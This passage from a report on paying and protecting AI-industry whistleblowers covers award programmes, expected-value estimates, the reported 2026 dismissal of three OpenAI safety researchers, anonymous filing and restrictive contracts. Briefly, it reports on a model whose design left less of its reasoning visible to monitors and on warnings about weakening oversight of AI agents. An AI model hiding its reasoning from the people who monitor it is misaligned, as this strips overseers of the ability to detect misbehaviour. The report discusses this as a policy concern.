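Political interest can also work in whistleblowers' favour. The current administration has expanded the Justice Department's corporate programme to cover tariff fraud and immigration violations, among other things, and added rewards for reporting cartels and benefit fraud. It seems keen to pay for tips on its priorities. An AI insider might therefore have a better chance of being paid for reporting smuggled chips or a fraud against the government than for reporting a skipped safety test.

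The rebound in SEC awards is some evidence that a legal duty to pay can survive a change of government. Many of the people paid in 2026 must have reported under an earlier administration, and the new one still owed them at least 10% of the money collected. But this duty begins only once the SEC has won a case, and the law does not require the agency to bring one.

Qui tam lawsuits give whistleblowers more independence, because a whistleblower can continue without the government. They produced $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion that the government recovered under the False Claims Act in 2024. But the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 that the government can have such a case dismissed over the whistleblower's objection. A federal judge in Florida has ruled that these lawsuits are unconstitutional because the whistleblower acts for the United States without being appointed. An appeals court heard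 arguments about that ruling in December 2025. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes that the dispute doesn't threaten programmes in which people only pass on information.

State enforcement is another safeguard. California's case against OpenAI shows that a state can pursue an AI developer without federal help, although the case offers no reward to whistleblowers. A private fund with an independent adjudicator could also pay whistleblowers without waiting for a prosecutor to act.

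| Failure | Where it happened | What would have prevented or reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement action | A risk at every agency, and a growing one at the SEC | A right to sue without the agency, or an award that doesn't require a penalty |
| Nothing collected | SEC, September 2025 | A fixed award from money already set aside |
| Refusal on a technical ground | SEC | Advice before filing, and a chance to correct mistakes |
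| Ten-year waits | IRS | Deadlines for each decision, with part of the award paid before the taxpayer's appeals end |
| Fund too small | CFTC | A fund that grows with the awards it owes, and a separate budget for staff |
| Rules years late | Car safety | Full award terms in the law itself, in force from the first day |
| No dedicated fund or minimum | Money laundering | A fund and a guaranteed percentage in the original law |
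| Change of political will | A risk at any government programme | Mandatory awards with a right of appeal, plus an enforcer or payer outside that government |

Congress can enact most of these remedies through ordinary legislation, and it has already used several. Political will is the hardest thing to secure, because a later Congress can repeal a mandatory award as easily as an earlier one passed it.

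### What the promise is worth today

An insider can combine these risks into one figure. If *S* is the penalty collected, *k* the insider's share, *p* the chance of being paid, *r* the yearly interest rate and *t* the wait in years, the award's expected value today is

**p × k × S ÷ (1 + r)^t**

Suppose the penalty is $1 million, the insider's share is 30%, the interest rate is 5% and the wait is five years. A certain, immediate award would be worth $300,000. The wait reduces this to about $235,000, and a 10% chance of payment reduces it further to about $23,500. The penalty would have to be about $85 million for the award to match a certain loss of $2 million, the high estimate for Kokotajlo's equity.

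At a 50% chance of payment, the reward from the same $1 million penalty is worth about $117,500 to the insider, and a penalty of about $17 million is enough for the reward to match the equity. The other rows show the results for an 11-year wait, like the IRS's, and for a six-month wait, as in the cartel case if the tip followed the launch.

| Chance of payment | Wait | Value today of a share in $1 million | Penalty needed to match $2 million |
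|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 years | $17,500 | $114 million |
| 10% | 5 years | $23,500 | $85 million |
| 10% | 6 months | $29,300 | $68 million |
| 50% | 5 years | $117,500 | $17 million |
| 50% | 6 months | $146,400 | $14 million |

The 30% share is realistic for small cases. The SEC presumes it when the largest possible award is no more than $5 million and nothing the whistleblower did counts against them. In 2024, it applied the presumption in about 90% of the cases where the award was small enough. The $5 million limit corresponds to about $16.7 million in collected sanctions, just short of the $17 million in the table. For an $85 million penalty, the SEC could choose any share from 10% to 30%. At 10%, the penalty would have to be about $255 million to produce the same award as 30% of $85 million.

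The 5% interest rate favours the programme. Someone who has lost a salary and is borrowing to pay a lawyer might discount the future at 15% a year, which lowers the value of the original example to about $14,900. But the insider might keep the equity. If the chance of losing it is 25%, the expected loss is $500,000, and the penalty needed falls to about $21 million if the chance of payment is 10%, or $4.3 million if the chance of payment is 50%.

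The chance of payment scales the value of the whole reward, so improving it can matter more than raising the insider's percentage of the penalty. With a 10% chance of payment and a five-year wait, a promise of the entire $1 million penalty would be worth about $78,400 to the insider. A promise of 30% with a 50% chance of payment and the same wait would be worth about 50% more.

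## Whether an insider can stay safe until a reward is paid

If an award takes five years to arrive, an insider has to endure any retaliation by the company in the meantime. The company can act without proof of who sent the tip, since most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, provided the real reason isn't illegal.

### What an insider can lose

An Anthropic engineer on the median pay of about $557,000 a year gets roughly half of it in shares. Tech companies usually grant shares that vest over four years, so this engineer might join with a grant of about $1.1 million. Losing the job after 18 months would mean forfeiting the remaining 30 months of shares, worth about $700,000 at the original price. In 2024 people criticised OpenAI for threatening shares that Kokotajlo had already earned. A company doesn't need to threaten unvested shares, because they normally lapse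 when someone leaves.

A ban on retaliation doesn't help someone who resigns by choice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 before his equity vested, according to NDTV. He warned publicly that some AI researchers see a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article syndicated by Hindustan Times, reports that METR's account of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him days earlier.

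The company can also sue for breach of confidentiality or theft of trade secrets. In the United States each side generally pays its own lawyers, and defending a trade secret case that reaches trial can cost more than $1 million, so an insider could lose their savings even if they win.

Foreign employees who lose their jobs have less time than their colleagues to find new ones. Those on common skilled-worker visas usually have up to 60 days after the job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the US. If they leave, they could still receive an award abroad years later, but it wouldn't restore the life they had in the US.

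Some critics of AI companies have found good jobs afterwards. AIWI traced the named signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter and found William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler working at Anthropic. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Jacob Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. But these are well-known safety researchers who criticised the industry in general terms. An engineer who gave a regulator one company's test records might worry a prospective employer much more, and a specialist in data centre networking can't easily move to a safety nonprofit.

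### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. Researchers read the reasoning that such models write before answering because it can reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak.

OpenAI's security team called in several employees, including the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. According to Hindustan Times, the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside researcher. Balesni says investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. They found that some of the three had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to chat with him and had set those messages to delete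 automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. The news was public by 1 October, when CBS News published *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

The researchers had work reasons to talk to Greenblatt. METR had hired him to help read the logs of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read, and Greenblatt had drafted a similar proposal.

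In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the allegations they knew about. The table combines the letter with what they told journalists and posted online.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation |
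| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had been trying to get rid of the access, which dated from recruiting work, and she reported opening a sensitive message by accident |

All three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. They also deny leaking to The Information and argue that its story hurt their effort to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies being the source. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Korbak believes he was fired because he warned for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think.

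OpenAI denies this. Its research leaders wrote, in a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), that investigators had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's email access in itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks she did wrong.

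OpenAI did have reason to worry about spying. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. But the company has published no evidence against the three researchers, who say they never received a written explanation.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply. By late November, there was no public sign of a lawsuit or settlement, and no independent body had announced a finding on whether the dismissals were retaliation.

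### Why retaliation would be hard to prove

OpenAI considers some of what the researchers call safety work a breach of its rules. Suppose Korbak sent Greenblatt a Signal message about which logs METR needed. Korbak could use it to show that he was helping the investigation, and OpenAI could use it to show that he had used an unapproved channel. Both would be right, so a court would still have to decide why OpenAI dismissed him.

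California law makes that decision somewhat easier for employees. Once they show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the burden of proof shifts to the company, as it would under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. But Charlie Bullock, co-author of *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, says California protects only reports to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, not disclosures to private third parties or the press. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes him as saying that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations, though he hadn't formed a firm view of the dismissals. One reason to agree is that a company could hardly keep secrets if its staff could share them with anyone who claimed to work on safety.

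The three also raised concerns inside OpenAI, and California law can protect internal reports. Section 1102.5 would protect them only if they suspected a breach of law. SB 53 might cover researchers in their positions, but only if they were reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A warning that future models will be harder to monitor could be too general for a court to accept.

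If the researchers sued, their lawyers would look for colleagues who had done the same things and kept their jobs. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If many employees used them for work without punishment, OpenAI's explanation would look weaker. The company could reply that those employees weren't messaging a suspected leaker. It could also argue that it tolerates criticism, since 394 employees signed a petition for slower AI development. OpenAI holds most of the records needed to check these arguments, and the researchers would probably have to sue to see them.

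OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had removed sensitive details from a planning document before sharing it with outside researchers for feedback, and that colleagues often did this. Balesni gave much the same defence two years later.

OpenAI said it dismissed a safety executive in January 2026 for discrimination, which is at least separate from the concerns she had raised. She denies the accusation, but an investigator could interview witnesses about it without deciding whether her safety concerns were justified. In the October case, even a full set of the messages might not establish why OpenAI acted.

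Written rules would prevent some of these disputes. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" and told employees to share information with them, except for categories such as model architectures. A similar rule would have made it clearer to Korbak what he could tell METR. It would have helped Balesni less, because his proposal concerned the design of future models and METR wasn't the only group he needed to persuade.

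### How a company can identify an anonymous source

Suppose 12 people know about a bad test result and one of them tips off an agency. If the company has no other evidence, each of the 12 has about an 8% chance of being the source. If one of them had complained about the result in a meeting, and the company thinks this makes that person ten times as likely to be the source as each of the others, that person's chance rises to 10 ÷ (10 + 11), or about 48%. If 200 people had known the result, the same complaint would raise it to only about 5%.

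An insider who first raises a problem with a manager may become the main suspect if someone reports it to an agency. Companies also log who opens and copies files. They need those logs to stop spies from stealing model weights, so better security against theft makes anonymous reporting harder. An insider can avoid the logs by reporting from memory, but an agency that receives thousands of tips is less likely to act on a description than on a document.

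Precautions may make people look guilty. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI cited their disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them. If they had refused to unlock their phones, the company might have taken that as a sign of guilt too.

Whoever pays for a tip also has to check it, and the check can expose the source. If a regulator demands one obscure test log, the company will wonder how the regulator knew it existed. Requesting every test result on six models hides the source better, but the results take longer to read and the company has more to object to. A private fund has no power to demand records, so it would have to question the insider more closely or ask the company.

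OpenAI's new arrangements with outside evaluators could also expose employees who share information. In November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and may talk only to certain people. If Apollo asked OpenAI to confirm a hidden test result, the company would therefore have few possible sources to consider.

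### Filing through a lawyer

An insider who reports to the SEC anonymously signs the tip form under penalty of perjury and gives it to a lawyer, who checks their identity and keeps the signed original. The lawyer then sends the SEC a version without the name, and investigators can question the lawyer instead of the insider. The insider must also agree that the lawyer will hand over the original if the SEC suspects deliberate lies.

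Filing anonymously through a lawyer protects well against someone at the agency leaking the insider's name. It protects much less when the facts in the tip point to one person, because the lawyer can't remove those facts without weakening the case. The SEC must keep confidential anything that could reasonably reveal a whistleblower, but there are exceptions, including for evidence that a defendant is entitled to see in a public case. An insider may also have to testify. Many AI employees don't know a lawyer who understands both securities law and model evaluations, so they have to find one and keep those calls and messages off company devices.

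Anonymity can weaken a later claim of retaliation. To win, an employee generally has to show that the company knew or suspected they had reported something. If they hid their identity successfully, the company can say it didn't know. Reporting openly exposes the employee to retaliation but also creates a dated record that the company knew. An insider who expects the company to identify the source within days may be better off reporting openly.

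### The risk of telling the company first

Paul Somers, a vice-president at the data-centre company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected violations of securities law. The company dismissed him before he had reported anything to the SEC, and he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Act's protection against retaliation didn't cover him, because Congress had defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC.

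The ruling puts employees at risk if they report internally first and rely on the SEC's 120-day grace period. If the company dismisses them on day 30, before they have written to the SEC, they may still qualify for the award but can't use Dodd-Frank's remedies, which include double back pay and the right to sue directly in federal court.

Other laws fill part of this gap. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects internal reports of fraud at listed companies, so it now covers Anthropic employees, but it generally doesn't cover those at OpenAI, which is still private. The Act doesn't double back pay, and employees must first complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. California's section 1102.5 covers internal reports of illegal conduct at both companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover such reports, along with reports of some dangers that break no law.

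Until Congress passes it, an insider who wants Dodd-Frank's protection should write to the SEC before telling a manager, or at the same time. This is bad for companies that want to hear about problems early, though early warnings don't always help. Casar and his colleagues, citing the *New York Times*, wrote that months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

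### Contracts that discourage reporting

The SEC can enforce Rule 21F-17, its ban on obstructing reports to the agency, without finding anyone whom an agreement silenced. Its first case under the rule, in 2015, was against KBR, an engineering company. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that the company could discipline them for discussing the matter with outsiders without its legal department's approval. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of no employee who had kept quiet because of the statement.

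Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a July 2024 complaint to the SEC that employees had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that the company's ban on criticism made no exception for reports to the SEC. They also alleged that employees had to waive their right to whistleblower awards. The SEC had already fined other companies for such waivers in 2016. Even if a waiver is unenforceable, an insider who believes it is valid has no financial reason to report.

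OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Five senators led by Brian Schatz then wrote to Altman about the agreements and reports of rushed safety tests, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI*. In the letter, which Schatz's office published, the senators noted that OpenAI requires its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and asked whether OpenAI followed the same practices itself.

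AIWI reports that neither the SEC nor OpenAI has publicly disclosed any action on the complaint. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have looked into the agreements and closed the case without announcing it. Rule 21F-17 wouldn't have applied to contacts like Korbak's or Balesni's anyway, because it covers communication with the SEC and they were talking to outside researchers.

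### Company policies on raising concerns

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy bans retaliation and tells employees they may report to government agencies such as the SEC. AIWI says the protection may be a voluntary promise that employees can't enforce. It also says it's unclear how independent the people who handle complaints are of the legal department, human resources and senior executives, and that the company could use lawyer-client confidentiality to keep the results of an internal investigation out of a later lawsuit.

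As of January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company with its full whistleblowing policy online, according to AIWI, though Anthropic had shared details and promised to publish its own. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, scores companies in its AI Safety Index on whether they have made clear that their agreements don't restrict reports about safety. Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google each received 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received 0.

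A company with a good score can still retaliate, because the score measures its public promises. In the op-ed *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two co-authors who also support whistleblowers make the same complaint about voluntary oversight in general. OpenAI signed the White House's accord on outside evaluation two days before it dismissed the three researchers. Koch and his co-authors treat the dismissals as proof that self-policing fails, which goes further than the public evidence allows. But they are right that OpenAI investigated its own employees, decided they had broken its rules and then decided it had not retaliated.

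### Which costs money can repay

Some of the costs of reporting are financial, and a large enough award could cover them later. Others are losses that money can't undo.

| Cost | Can a reward repay it? | What could reduce it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and unvested shares | Yes, if the insider can afford to wait | A real risk that the company will have to pay back more than it saved |
| Legal fees | Yes, especially if a fund pays bills as they arrive | Faster rulings, and fee awards to insiders who win |
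| The right to stay in the US | No | Permission to stay and work during a dispute |
| Rejection by other AI companies | Partly, by paying for a career change or early retirement | A ban on blacklisting, although it is hard to prove |
| Colleagues' fear of reporting | Perhaps for those who mainly fear losing income | Visible penalties for companies that retaliate |

Even counting only financial costs, enforcement can be worth as much as a large reward. Suppose dismissal would cost the engineer the $700,000 in unvested shares, half a year's cash pay of about $140,000, and $100,000 in legal fees, for a total of $940,000. If the chance of dismissal is 50%, a little below the rate of retaliation of any kind in Beri and Baker's cases, the expected loss is $470,000. A law that halved the chance of dismissal would save the engineer $235,000 on average. With a 30% chance of payment, a five-year wait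 and a 5% interest rate, a reward would have to be $1 million to be worth as much.

That comparison assumes that companies fear the law enough to change what they do. A ban that takes years to enforce has the same weakness as a slow reward, and an employee who is rehired under a court order may still find the job unbearable. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He also says former colleagues have told him they're now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. If OpenAI did retaliate, a payment would compensate Korbak, but his colleagues still wouldn't know whether the company would do the same to them. An independent investigation could show them whether he lost his job for raising concerns or for breaking a rule they can avoid breaking.
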